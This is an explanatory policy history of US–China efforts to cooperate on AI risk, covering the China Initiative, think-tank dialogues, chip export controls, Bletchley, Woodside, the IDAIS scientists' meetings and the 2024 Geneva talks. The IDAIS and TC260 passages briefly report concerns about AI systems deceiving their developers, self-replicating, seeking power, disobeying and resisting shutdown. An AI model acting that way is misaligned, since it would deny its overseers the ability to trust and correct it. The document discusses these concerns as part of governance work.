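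The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to prosecute economic espionage and trade secret theft. Prosecutors also charged academics with hiding Chinese funding or appointments, and several of these cases collapsed. In January 2022 they dropped the charges against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, and the department ended the programme the next month. Critics said it cast suspicion on scientists because of their ancestry. Gabbott cites a 2021 survey of nearly 2,000 scientists in which more than 42 percent of those of Chinese descent in the United States felt that the government had racially profiled them.

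US and Chinese scientists still wrote far more AI papers together than scientists from any other pair of countries, according to Stanford University figures that Gabbott cites, though the number fell as relations worsened. The figures cover all AI research, so they show that personal ties persisted but not that anyone was working on safety.

Baidu's departure from the Partnership on AI was a more direct loss. The Partnership on AI (2018) had welcomed the company as its first Chinese member, and Tse later used that membership as his main example of cooperation on accidents. Baidu left in 2020, and the Partnership then had no Chinese members. IndiaAI, an Indian government portal, reported that the company cited financial constraints and said it was discussing a renewal. This explanation is hard to accept in full because the cost was probably small for a company of Baidu's size, but no public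 evidence shows that either government pushed it out.

### Misunderstanding or disagreement?

ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and three colleagues, based in Cambridge and Beijing, thought the two sides seemed further apart than they were. Their 2020 paper, *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*, drew on a July 2019 workshop with scholars from Britain, China and Japan. Several participants knew of meetings about the geopolitics of Chinese AI whose organisers had excluded Chinese people.

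The researchers acknowledged real disagreements, for instance over the individual's relationship to the state and how closely civilian and military institutions should work together. But they argued that misunderstanding did more to undermine trust than people usually supposed. China's social credit system was a patchwork of separate schemes, many aimed at fraud, but Western commentators often described it as a single score for each of 1.4 billion citizens. Figures for Chinese public spending on AI research that circulated widely in the United States may have been wrong by a factor of ten. Chinese scholars tended to treat the United States as if it were the whole of the West. The misunderstanding was uneven because Chinese researchers usually read English, while few Americans read Chinese.

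Gabbott reports another example from Fu Ying, who complained that Westerners had misread the State Council's 2017 plan. She said China wanted to become "a global innovative center, not 'the' only or exclusive center." Chinese has no articles, so the wording alone doesn't show which reading is right. But the plan's final target was first place in 2030, so her milder reading is only partly convincing.

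These cases show that misunderstandings were common, but the researchers did not try to measure how much of the mistrust came from them. Some of the most damaging decisions had nothing to do with mistranslation. American officials, for example, listed the surveillance companies because of how they believed the companies' products were being used in Xinjiang.

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues also argued that people can agree on what to do while disagreeing about why. They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who observed that judges often settle a case together without sharing a theory of justice. Buddhist and Western thinkers likewise give different reasons for supporting the same human rights. Critics had objected that such agreements might be too shallow to be meaningful or might break easily, but ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues replied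 that a norm with several independent justifications should be sturdier than one with a single justification.

Their example of the treaty banning nuclear weapons is less helpful, because no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The countries that joined had different philosophies, but they agreed to give up weapons they did not have. Cooperation on AI risk would require the two leading powers to accept limits on something they were both building.

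In 2021, MERICS analysts examined how Chinese AI ethics principles were applied in healthcare, autonomous driving and public security. The principles resembled European ones, but the analysts found a large gap between them and Chinese practice. They noted that other countries had such gaps too, though they thought China's was especially pronounced. Companies including Baidu, Tencent and Megvii had published ethics principles, but few had turned them into procedures. One foreign expert listed as a member of Megvii's ethics committee said he had never joined it. The analysts also linked Megvii to software for tracking ethnic minorities.

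According to the analysts, party leaders saw no contradiction between protecting the majority from harmful AI and using AI against a minority they regarded as a threat, because they ranked stability and security above individual rights.

Both groups used privacy as a test case. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues countered the belief that China did not care about privacy by pointing out that Chinese regulators had banned about 100 apps in 2019 for misusing personal data. MERICS analysts agreed that rules for companies were getting stricter, which they attributed partly to consumer anger, but added that the same rules left police and other state bodies almost free to collect what they wanted. Correcting the misunderstanding would therefore still leave a real disagreement about limits on the state.

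MERICS found similar words without similar conduct, which makes similar principles weaker evidence that the two sides agree. The finding does less to undermine the claim that they can share practices without sharing principles. The analysts found more substance where the Chinese state was not a system's main user and accidents would embarrass it. Health regulators had issued about a dozen policies, standards and assessment criteria. In February 2020 China's planning agency lowered its market-share targets for self-driving cars, which the analysts linked to growing concern about safety after fatal crashes. This is a modest example of officials giving something up, which the 2018 evidence lacked.

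For AI risk, it is therefore more useful to ask whether a given danger threatens the Chinese leadership's own aims. An AI system that escapes control would presumably threaten them, whereas surveillance serves them. Military AI is harder to classify, because an accident could start a war but commanders also expect the technology to help them win wars. Neither group of researchers examined how the armed forces behaved.

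### The commission's two tracks

In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an independent body chaired by Eric Schmidt, gave Congress its final report, which focused mainly on competition. NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* said the government was "not organizing or investing to win the technology competition". The commissioners wanted the foundations for using AI throughout the Defense Department in place by 2025 and drafted an executive order to create a Technology Competitiveness Council under the vice president.

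As Xu Klein reported in the South China Morning Post, the commissioners thought the United States could compete "without ending collaborative AI research and severing all technology commerce". NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* lists four ways to reduce risk: rigorous testing, discussing risks with competitors, international standards of practice, and limits on specific uses. The commissioners ruled out a binding ban on autonomous weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, they argued that a ban would deny the United States and its allies the benefit of such weapons.

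NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* (2021) proposed two sets of official talks with China. The State Department would lead a dialogue on science and technology, covering cooperation on problems such as climate change and disease as well as disputes over data, standards and intellectual property. A strategic security dialogue would cover AI-enabled weapons, including testing, doctrine and possible confidence-building measures. The commissioners wanted to keep the military talks separate so that quarrels elsewhere in the relationship would not disrupt them. They admitted that China had resisted a strategic dialogue of this kind for nearly a decade.

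By the end of 2022 the government had acted on much of the competitive side, with subsidies for chip factories and new export controls, but neither dialogue existed.

### The talks that China's military refused

In May 2022, Gregory Allen gave one reason for lower expectations. He had worked at CNAS, then as director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, before joining CSIS. In *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI*, published by CSIS, he disclosed that the Defense Department had twice asked the Chinese military to discuss reducing AI risk, and that it had refused both times to allow the topic on the agenda. The requests were unclassified, but the US government had not made them public.

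This was better evidence than he had in 2019, when he relied on published positions and on what Chinese officials and scholars told him. It showed what the PLA did when the Pentagon asked for a meeting that would have required very little of it. Public calls for dialogue continued. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel, had written in the New York Times in 2020 that the two countries would need rules for AI, and in November 2021 the party-owned Global Times praised China for urging regulation of military AI.

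Allen attributed the contrast partly to China's institutions. The PLA belongs to the Communist Party, not the government, so the foreign ministry cannot easily speak for it. He also thought Beijing had little incentive to talk, because it was already earning praise for proposing dialogue and the United States was publishing much about its own safety measures. He still considered talks worth pursuing. As an example of the danger, he described a Chinese early-warning system that wrongly reports an American attack and prompts a real strike.

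Allen's disclosure is limited evidence about AI. He was its only public source, and he gave neither the dates of the requests nor the PLA's reasons. The commission remarked on a decade of resistance, so the PLA may have been avoiding strategic talks in general. American officials tend to see such talks as a guard against accidents, while Chinese officers may see them as a way for the stronger side to learn about the weaker. If so, an offer to discuss only AI would probably fail for the same reasons as the others, no matter how sincerely Chinese scholars worried about the technology.

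Some analysts looked for evidence that did not depend on what Chinese officials told foreigners. Researchers at CSET noted that critics could dismiss Beijing's statements as "cheap talk", and studied what PLA officers and defence engineers wrote for one another. Another CSET study drew on 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 about obstacles to fielding military AI. Such articles can show whether Chinese defence specialists worry about reliability, but not whether commanders would discuss those worries with Americans.

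The prospects for official talks got worse in August 2022. After Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, Beijing cancelled a planned call between senior commanders, defence policy talks and meetings on maritime safety. It also suspended talks on climate change, which the commission had chosen as a natural subject for cooperation. The commission had hoped that a separate military channel would be safe from political quarrels, but military meetings were among the first things Beijing cut. The cancellations suggested to anyone planning talks on AI that China might treat the meetings themselves as a concession to withdraw.

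### The dialogue that survived

The Track 2 dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University's CISS, which Fu Ying and John Allen had started in October 2019, continued throughout this period. Allen was a retired Marine general and then president of Brookings. In *Rising to the Challenge* (Allen, Hass and Jones, 2021), he and two Brookings colleagues described strategic rivalry as the "new baseline reality".

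The first round took place in Beijing and the second in Munich in February 2020. The pandemic then moved the talks online. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* credits two private funders, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, and notes that the two teams deliberately worked quietly. They kept their findings confidential for the first 15 months. Xiao and Zhu (2024), in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, add that later in-person rounds took place in third countries, and that the two think tanks invited official observers and sent summary reports to their governments.

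These arrangements are much of the reason the dialogue survived. It did not need either government's money, and meeting in third countries spared each side a politically awkward visit. Officials could learn from it without having to defend it in public. It probably also helped that participants could not commit their governments to anything, so neither government had much reason to stop them.

However, the dialogue did slow down, although Xiao and Zhu write that the teams kept to two rounds a year even when relations were at their worst. CISS dates the fifth round to 30 October 2021, and its *China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Interim Report* (2024) dates the ninth to February 2024, so only three rounds took place in the more than two years between them.

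The participants found a fair amount of common ground. Fu and Allen, who led the two teams, published separate essays on the first three rounds in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (2020). Both teams agreed that AI systems fail in unexpected ways, that weapons using them should comply with international law, and that humans should keep appropriate oversight. The Chinese side proposed grading weapons on five levels of autonomy, from semi-automated to fully automated. At the fifth round, the teams worked through five imaginary crises involving autonomous systems. By early 2024, they had also agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

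Agreeing on terminology was harder. CISS proposed 64 terms for a glossary and Brookings 42, and the Chinese side reported joint interpretations of 25. Xiao and Zhu call this a consensus. Brookings is more cautious, saying that for the first six terms the teams compared their governments' official definitions and did not try to write a shared one. The two sides still disagreed about how to separate "autonomy" from "intelligence", a distinction that would matter a great deal in any agreement about which weapons to restrict.

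The dialogue could show that informed people from both countries were able to discuss military AI in detail and agree on some of the dangers. Some Chinese participants were close to the armed forces. Zhu Qichao, the Chinese project lead at the fifth round, worked at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, and the team included retired senior colonels and several members who asked not to be named. But the PLA was refusing to discuss the subject officially during these years, so talking with people close to the military was a poor guide to what the military would agree to.

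John Allen acknowledged that the shared views belonged to the experts and not necessarily to their governments. It was also fairly easy to agree that weapons should obey the law. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief who joined the American delegation, later argued in his reply to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that a more demanding agreement would be difficult to check, because the same software can serve civilian and military purposes and a drone with AI looks much like a drone without it. Inspectors would need access that might expose military secrets. More discussion could clarify this problem but would not remove it.

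### The chip controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department introduced export controls that applied to China as a whole. The rules had three main parts:

- **Chips.** Exporters needed a licence to send China the most powerful AI chips, defined by how fast they computed and how fast they exchanged data with other chips. The limits covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, which companies used to train large AI models.
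- **Supercomputers.** Suppliers needed a licence for a wide range of parts if they were going into Chinese supercomputers.
- **Chipmaking.** The department restricted equipment for Chinese factories that made advanced chips, and required American citizens and residents to get a licence before helping those factories.

Some of the restrictions covered products made abroad with American technology. Within weeks, Nvidia was selling Chinese customers the A800, a modified chip with slower connections that kept it under the limit.

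Commerce officials said that China was using advanced chips to build weapons, speed up military decisions and abuse human rights. In *Overtaking on the Curve*, Lee emphasises that the controls aimed to hold back Chinese military AI. He also notes that most Chinese analysts, and many foreign ones, thought the PLA was still far from any revolutionary use of AI, so the controls responded to what it might do later. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had announced a broader change three weeks before the controls. Washington had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in chip technology, but he now wanted "as large of a lead as possible".

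The controls posed a different problem for Beijing than the Entity List did. A listed company could argue that it had changed its conduct, but no Chinese company could escape a countrywide rule that way. The controls also targeted hardware, China's weakest area in Jeffrey Ding's 2018 index. Without advanced chips, the State Council's goals for 2030 would be much harder to reach.

Chinese diplomats also had a specific demand, which was that Washington lift the restrictions. In June 2023 Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, told Secretary of State Antony Blinken that the United States must stop "suppressing" Chinese technology, and access to chips became China's main demand when the two governments discussed AI. Some people later proposed trading chips for safety commitments. The American justification for the restrictions made even modest talks harder, because officials who wanted to discuss the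 dangers of military AI represented a government that had just cited those dangers as a reason to restrict China's access to chips.

Supporters of the controls could fairly answer that China was already reluctant before they were issued. The PLA had turned down the Pentagon's requests before May 2022, and Beijing had cancelled the military talks in August, two months before the controls appeared.

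## Chatbots, Bletchley and the Biden–Xi meeting, 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than eight weeks after Washington introduced the chip controls. Until then, specialists had discussed AI risk between the two countries mostly in terms of weapons, accidents and surveillance. By the spring of 2023, American legislators and company heads were asking whether the most capable systems might escape human control, and they brought up China mainly as a reason not to slow AI development.

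### The pause letter and the reply to it

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. MIRI notes that Yi Zeng, who directs an AI ethics centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed both.

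The standard objection to a pause was that China would not stop. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive, rejects this argument in CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, summarizing it as "if we slow down, China won't". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed the May statement on extinction risk, but he had warned the Senate that month that regulation could slow American industry until "China or somebody else makes faster progress." Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, said the United States had to "make sure we move fastest on the technology."

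The argument that restricting American technology companies helps China is older than ChatGPT. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told Congress that breaking up Facebook would only strengthen its Chinese competitors. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of large technology companies, published *US-China AI Race* (2023) in April, less than three weeks after the pause letter. The paper described how industry and national security figures were using this argument to oppose antitrust and privacy rules and to support state help for AI development.

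Some critics of the letter objected for different reasons. Asia Society's *Picking the Rose, Leaving the Thorn* quotes a response by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who accused the letter's backers of "fearmongering and AI hype". They also denied that the race was "a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run", and wanted regulation to constrain the companies.

Anyone who opposes a pause because China will not stop is also assuming that Chinese laboratories would catch up before the Americans resumed, and that a Chinese lead would do more harm than the pause prevented. China specialists could help most in judging whether China would catch up.

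### How fast, and how carefully?

Foreign Affairs published *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* on 2 June, three days after another essay on Chinese AI. In it, Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) rejected the idea that American regulation would give China the lead in AI. Helen Toner of CSET and Jeffrey Ding, by then a professor at George Washington University, had made a similar case against Kai-Fu Lee in 2018. Jenny Xiao is a different person from Tsinghua's Xiao Qian.

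Chinese researchers had told Toner and colleagues that the country's large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, were at least two or three years behind the best American ones. They also examined the models that had alarmed Americans. WuDao 2.0, released in Beijing in 2021, had ten times as many parameters (the internal numbers that determine how a model processes information) as OpenAI's GPT-3, but its makers had inflated the count by combining the predictions of several models. Baidu launched its chatbot, Ernie Bot, with prerecorded examples. Seventeen of the Chinese language models the team studied used Nvidia chips, and only three used Chinese-made ones.

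Chinese developers also had to avoid forbidden subjects. One chief executive joked to Xiao that a Chinese model could not count to ten, because "eight, nine" would allude to the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Rules in force since January 2023 required providers to "dispel rumors" that their products spread, and draft rules from April would have required developers to verify that their training data was true.

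Toner and colleagues compared Chinese laboratories to a cyclist coasting in the leaders' slipstream, since they advanced largely by reproducing and adjusting foreign research. This was a strong argument against opponents of a short pause, because six months would not close a gap of two or three years, and Chinese laboratories would probably slow down too if the leaders published less. The argument is much weaker for a pause of several years, because Chinese laboratories would have time to develop their own methods.

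They made a good case that the gap was large in mid-2023, but did not establish how long it would last. The regulatory burden was already shrinking. In July, Chinese regulators issued final rules that asked developers to improve the accuracy of training data rather than guarantee it, and exempted systems not offered to the public. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that surprised Americans, according to American Affairs.

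Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley of CNAS were worried about accidents. Drexel and Kelley (2023), in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, began with Chernobyl, where a flawed reactor, operators' mistakes and an authoritarian government's handling of the crisis caused the worst nuclear disaster of the Cold War while everyone was watching the arms race. They thought AI accidents were most likely to become catastrophes in China, for three reasons:

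- **Optimism about technology.** In a 2022 survey by the polling company Ipsos, nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans.
- **"Disaster amnesia".** Officials suppress news of accidents, so the public cannot press for reform. Drexel and Kelley cited the high-speed train collision near Wenzhou in 2011, after which the authorities buried wreckage.
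- **Bad crisis management.** Local officials hide bad news from their superiors. China covered up the SARS outbreak of 2002 for about four months, and weeks passed before it acknowledged that COVID-19 spread between people.

Drexel and Kelley expected readers to object that China was behind in AI and was regulating it. They replied that someone could steal or copy an advanced model and remove its safety features, and that much of China's AI law was meant to keep companies obedient and competitive.

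The two pairs of claims are compatible because the essays answer different questions. Toner and colleagues asked how fast Chinese developers could advance, while Drexel and Kelley asked how carefully those developers would handle the technology they had, and a country can be both behind and careless. The essays' accounts of Chinese rules are also compatible, since a censorship rule can burden a company heavily without stopping its model from helping someone make a pathogen.

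Drexel and Kelley's evidence has a weakness too, because they chose disasters that fit their argument. They did not compare accident rates across Chinese industries or look for cases in which Chinese regulators had been cautious, such as those the MERICS analysts had found in healthcare and self-driving cars. Public optimism is also a poor measure of how carefully engineers test a model. The cover-ups are stronger evidence, because they concern what officials did in emergencies and because they recurred after China had spent $850 million on health systems meant to prevent them.

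If, as this evidence suggests, Chinese laboratories are likely to have accidents that spread across borders, Americans have more to gain from a safety agreement but less reason to expect Beijing to report an accident honestly. Drexel and Kelley mostly recommended measures that did not need Chinese consent, such as restricting the flow of easily weaponised research and monitoring foreign laboratories for danger. They also wanted American diplomats to promote global safety standards.

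In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley said few people in China were warning about AI and wondered whether official support for standards was "all for show". Drexel thought verification might come too slowly to be useful. Asked whether Beijing would make AI talks depend on the wider relationship, as it had with climate talks, he said it was too early to tell. In his view, Beijing could use climate talks as leverage because it knew how much the Biden administration cared about climate change, but neither government yet knew how high a priority AI would be.

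### The arms-control analogy

On 13 October 2023, Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated the first limits on Soviet missile launchers, and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison proposed that Biden and Xi begin talks on controlling AI. *The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023) accepted much of the case against a pause in AI development. No great power, they wrote, had ever given up a technology that it feared a rival might use to threaten its survival. They compared Elon Musk's call for a six-month pause to the American plan of 1946 to hand all atomic weapons to a United Nations authority. The Soviet Union rejected that plan and tested its own bomb in 1949.

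However, the two rivals later found it in their shared interest to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, restrict missile defences and work together to keep other countries from getting the bomb. Kissinger and Allison saw a similar opening in AI because only the United States and China had the talent and computing capacity to train the most sophisticated models. They wanted Biden and Xi to meet around the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco that November. Each would explain how he judged the risks, what his country was doing about catastrophic uses, and how it kept its companies from exporting those risks. Scientists from both countries would prepare the next round of talks, and an agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities might eventually follow.

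They admitted that AI differed from nuclear weapons in important ways, and three of these matter most for whether an agreement could hold.

Negotiators could limit the number of missile silos and check it, because silos are large, fixed and visible from a satellite. Kissinger and Allison thought AI offered nothing similar, because "the essence of artificial intelligence is conceptual." That seems overstated, since training the most capable models takes very large numbers of specialised chips in buildings that use a great deal of power. Kissinger and Allison also wanted a national commission to require assessments of this computing capacity. A finished model is much harder to count, since anyone who holds the file can copy it.

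Early arms control relied on satellites and on instruments that could detect a nuclear test from far away. The United States and the Soviet Union did not inspect each other's missile sites until the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, more than forty years after Hiroshima. A training run is harder to detect from a distance than a nuclear explosion, so an AI agreement would need intrusive inspections much earlier in the relationship. Kissinger and Allison also thought AI was moving too fast for long negotiations.

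Governments built and owned nuclear weapons, so a president who signed a treaty could carry it out. In AI, private companies choose which models to train and what risks to accept. Stokes (2023), a CNAS specialist on Asian security, called this the inverse of the Cold War, when technology spread from the military to business. Washington would have to pass laws binding its companies before it could promise Beijing anything about their models.

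Allison became more doubtful about the analogy within a year. In 2023 he and Kissinger had called the differences "at least as significant as the similarities." By October 2024, in *The National Insecurity of AI*, Allison (2024) judged the differences "more salient" and dismissed the idea of nationalising AI companies as "sheer fantasy." He expected Washington to have no more success limiting AI than it had had with social media, unless a catastrophe occurred. He still favoured talks, though many American strategists considered them futile.

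He thought the overlap of interests from the nuclear age would carry over. Washington and Moscow would each have preferred a monopoly on the bomb, but preferred sharing it with one rival to sharing it with many. Each also wanted the other's leaders to keep firm control of the weapons. The United States and China have similar reasons to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and to want each other's systems under control, and they can act on both without counting each other's systems. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) likewise judged a ban on all military uses of AI probably infeasible because the technology is so widely available, but that leaves room for limits on particular uses.

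*AI, arms control and the new cold war*, a commentary in Australia's The Strategist, raised a more political objection. It doubted that Washington could persuade Beijing to help build a system against the spread of dangerous AI while using export controls to stop advanced AI chips reaching China. When the superpowers promoted the nuclear nonproliferation treaty, both already had the weapons, whereas the chip controls were meant to keep China from having what the United States had. On 17 October 2023, four days after Kissinger and Allison's essay appeared, the Commerce Department tightened the controls to cover modified Nvidia chips that had fallen below the earlier limits.

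China had also stayed out of the treaties that limited American and Soviet arsenals, so its officials lacked the decades of practice that made the later ones possible. The PLA's two refusals to discuss AI risk with the Pentagon were a more recent guide to the prospects for talks than anything Moscow had done. Arms control between Washington and Moscow was also weakening. FIIA's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* points out that the United States left the 1987 treaty in 2019 and that Russia suspended its part in the last treaty limiting long-range warheads in 2023. The analogy is a good reason to start talks, but it gives little reason to expect treaties from them.

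### Bletchley

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, invited China to the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. His predecessor Liz Truss asked him to withdraw the invitation, arguing that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and would not keep to anything agreed at the summit. Sunak answered that any serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. Musk, who attended, thanked Sunak for inviting China and said that if the Chinese were absent "it's pointless", according to Asia News Network's *Hopes expressed for US-China collaboration on AI* (2024).

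As a compromise, Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, joined the first day, but the British organisers limited the main session of the second day to friendly governments and companies. That group, which did not include China, agreed on government testing of new models.

China, the United States and more than two dozen other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration. According to its text, many AI risks are "inherently international in nature" and countries can best deal with them through cooperation. The declaration did not require signatories to test, report or limit anything.

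Sunak could fairly say that China had agreed in public, at a meeting run by an American ally, that frontier AI was dangerous. But signing the declaration required almost no concession from Beijing, whose diplomats were already making similar statements. In July 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, had told the Security Council that mankind must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments", and in October the foreign ministry had published a Global AI Governance Initiative supporting an international AI institution under the UN. The declaration contained no promises that Beijing could break, so it could not show whether Truss was right to doubt that Beijing would keep its promises.

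The governments at Bletchley commissioned a regular scientific review of AI risks, a lasting product of the summit in which specialists from many countries could take part. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts, with an advisory panel nominated by 29 nations and three international bodies.

### Woodside

On 15 November 2023, Biden and Xi met at an estate in Woodside, California, alongside the Asia-Pacific summit. They agreed to restore the military contacts that Beijing had cut after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and to cooperate against fentanyl trafficking. They also agreed that officials from the two governments would discuss the risks of advanced AI systems and how to make them safer. They announced no agenda, date or list of participants, and the first talks took place in Geneva six months later.

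Four days before the meeting, the South China Morning Post reported, citing unnamed sources, that Biden and Xi would pledge to ban the use of AI in autonomous weapons such as drones and in the control of nuclear warheads. Neither government's account of the meeting included either pledge.

The forecast about drones was implausible from the start. Both armed forces were investing in autonomous weapons, and Gregory Allen had judged the ban China supported to be useless. The two governments would give up much less by making a promise about nuclear weapons. American policy already kept humans involved in any decision to use them, and it is hard to see what a Chinese leader would gain by delegating that choice to a machine. A year later, Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision, so the newspaper's sources may have been describing a proposal that was not yet ready.

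Biden and Xi met within five weeks of Kissinger and Allison's call for a leaders' meeting, but AI was one of several items and they agreed only to talk about it. Still, the two governments had officially agreed to discuss a subject that the PLA had kept off the agenda as recently as 2022.

Opinions in the following weeks differed on what the talks could achieve. In January 2024 Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, told the Financial Times that the two countries could work together to reduce risks and assess what AI systems can do, despite their trade disputes. She said the tools for assessing models were "very weak today", which gave both sides a technical problem to work on.

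Sourabh Gupta of the Institute for China-America Studies, a Washington think tank, told China Daily that Washington was running safety talks and chip restrictions "on entirely separate tracks", and he saw almost no scope for trading one against the other. He expected the talks to settle on the least both sides could accept, preventing fundamental harms, "especially in the military sphere". The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons fits that forecast well. China's foreign ministry, asked about Prabhakar's remarks, called for cooperation without "decoupling, severing of supply chains nor fence-building", already linking the subjects Washington wanted to keep apart.

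### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

While the governments were arranging to talk, scientists had begun their own series of meetings. On 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley summit, researchers from the United States, China, Britain, Canada and elsewhere met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. The conveners were Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. Bengio and Yao had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Zhang was a former president of Baidu. The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit, now runs the series, known as IDAIS. The series had held five meetings by mid-2026, and IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* describes four of them.

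| Meeting | Main subject | What the signatories wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Uncontrolled frontier AI | Coordinated research and governance to prevent unacceptable risks |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines | Five limits on what AI systems may do, with registration of the largest models |
| Venice, September 2024 | AI safety as a global public good | Emergency planning, proof of safety before release, research on verification |
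| Shanghai, July 2025 | Deception by AI systems | Mandatory safety testing, and red lines that an international body could help verify |
| London, 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse | Joint prevention by states, and stronger safeguards on frontier models |

The Beijing statement is the most specific about conduct. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

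- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- take actions to unduly increase its power and influence
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
- autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

Governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and countries that did not meet common standards would lose access to global markets. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines. The signatories also asked companies and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They left words such as "unduly" and "substantially" undefined, which makes agreement easier, but a regulator would need to define them.

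At Venice, the scientists turned to the problem of inspection that Kissinger and Allison had raised. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) asked states to treat safety as an area of cooperation, separate from competition over capabilities. Developers of the most capable systems would submit a "safety case", a quantitative argument that would convince other scientists that the design is safe. The signatories wanted new funds to pay for ways to check these claims without exposing secrets, including independent audits, software records and mechanisms built into chips. States might eventually use these methods to check each other's claims.

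By the London meeting, the scientists were less focused on distant dangers. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports their warning that people with minimal technical skill would be able to carry out some cyberattacks within a year that previously only states could manage. Kissinger and Allison thought rivals could agree on this kind of threat because it endangers both governments.

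The Chinese participants included prominent figures. Fu Ying and the State Council adviser Xue Lan both signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements. The head of the AI company Zhipu and ByteDance's head of research signed the Beijing statement, and two people from CAICT, the government think tank, signed the Shanghai one. Participants met senior Chinese officials after the Beijing and Shanghai sessions, and the organisers report that the officials at the Beijing session were enthusiastic about the red lines.

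Fu, Yao and Xue also became leading figures in CnAISDA, which advises the government and represents China abroad. Singer and his co-authors at Carnegie found its claim to have official support credible but its exact relationship to the state unclear. The official standing of the statements is similarly unclear. People this close to the government would probably not sign a text that the party leadership strongly opposed, so a signature is some evidence that Beijing tolerates the ideas. But it does not show that the security ministries or the PLA accept them, and the published lists of signatories for the first four meetings include no one with a stated military post.

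Yaqi Li, in China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), writes that Chinese researchers' closeness to government worries Western researchers, who cannot always tell whether a Chinese co-author is giving an independent view or the state's. The American participants, by contrast, are mostly academics and nonprofit staff, funded by private foundations, and Li notes that a different set of think tanks supplies most of the advice in Washington. A Chinese signature may therefore be better evidence of official opinion than an American one.

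The invitations also affect the results, because scientists who think the danger is exaggerated have little reason to attend. Some signatories also write about US–China cooperation as analysts. One is Saad Siddiqui, who works for the Safe AI Forum and signed the Venice and Shanghai statements.

A better test of influence is whether the scientists' ideas appear in documents the state writes for its own use. In September 2026 TC260, the committee that sets China's cybersecurity and AI standards, listed deception and autonomous disobedience among the risks of AI models and discussed reports of systems resisting shutdown, according to MIRI. These points overlap considerably with the scientists' statements, but the committee could have drawn on the same published research without being influenced by the dialogues.

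## The Geneva talks and what they taught, 2024

On 14 May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi met at Woodside, American and Chinese officials held talks in Geneva on AI risk. In a press call the Friday before, American officials promised an exchange of views on technical risks but no particular deliverables, according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* quoted an American official telling reporters that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation". The official also said the talks were not meant to promote technical collaboration. Washington had therefore ruled out in advance both the negotiation over technology protection that Beijing most wanted and the exchange of safety methods that American specialists had proposed in 2019.

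### Who went and what they said

The two governments published short, separate accounts of the talks. The White House released the *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). The Chinese foreign ministry released its own account, which Geopolitechs translated.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Tarun Chhabra, National Security Council; Seth Center, State Department | Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania |
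| Other bodies present | Commerce Department | Science and industry ministries, planning agency, internet regulator, the party's foreign affairs office |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, including by China | American restrictions on Chinese AI |
| Wider aim | A global consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | A leading role for the United Nations |
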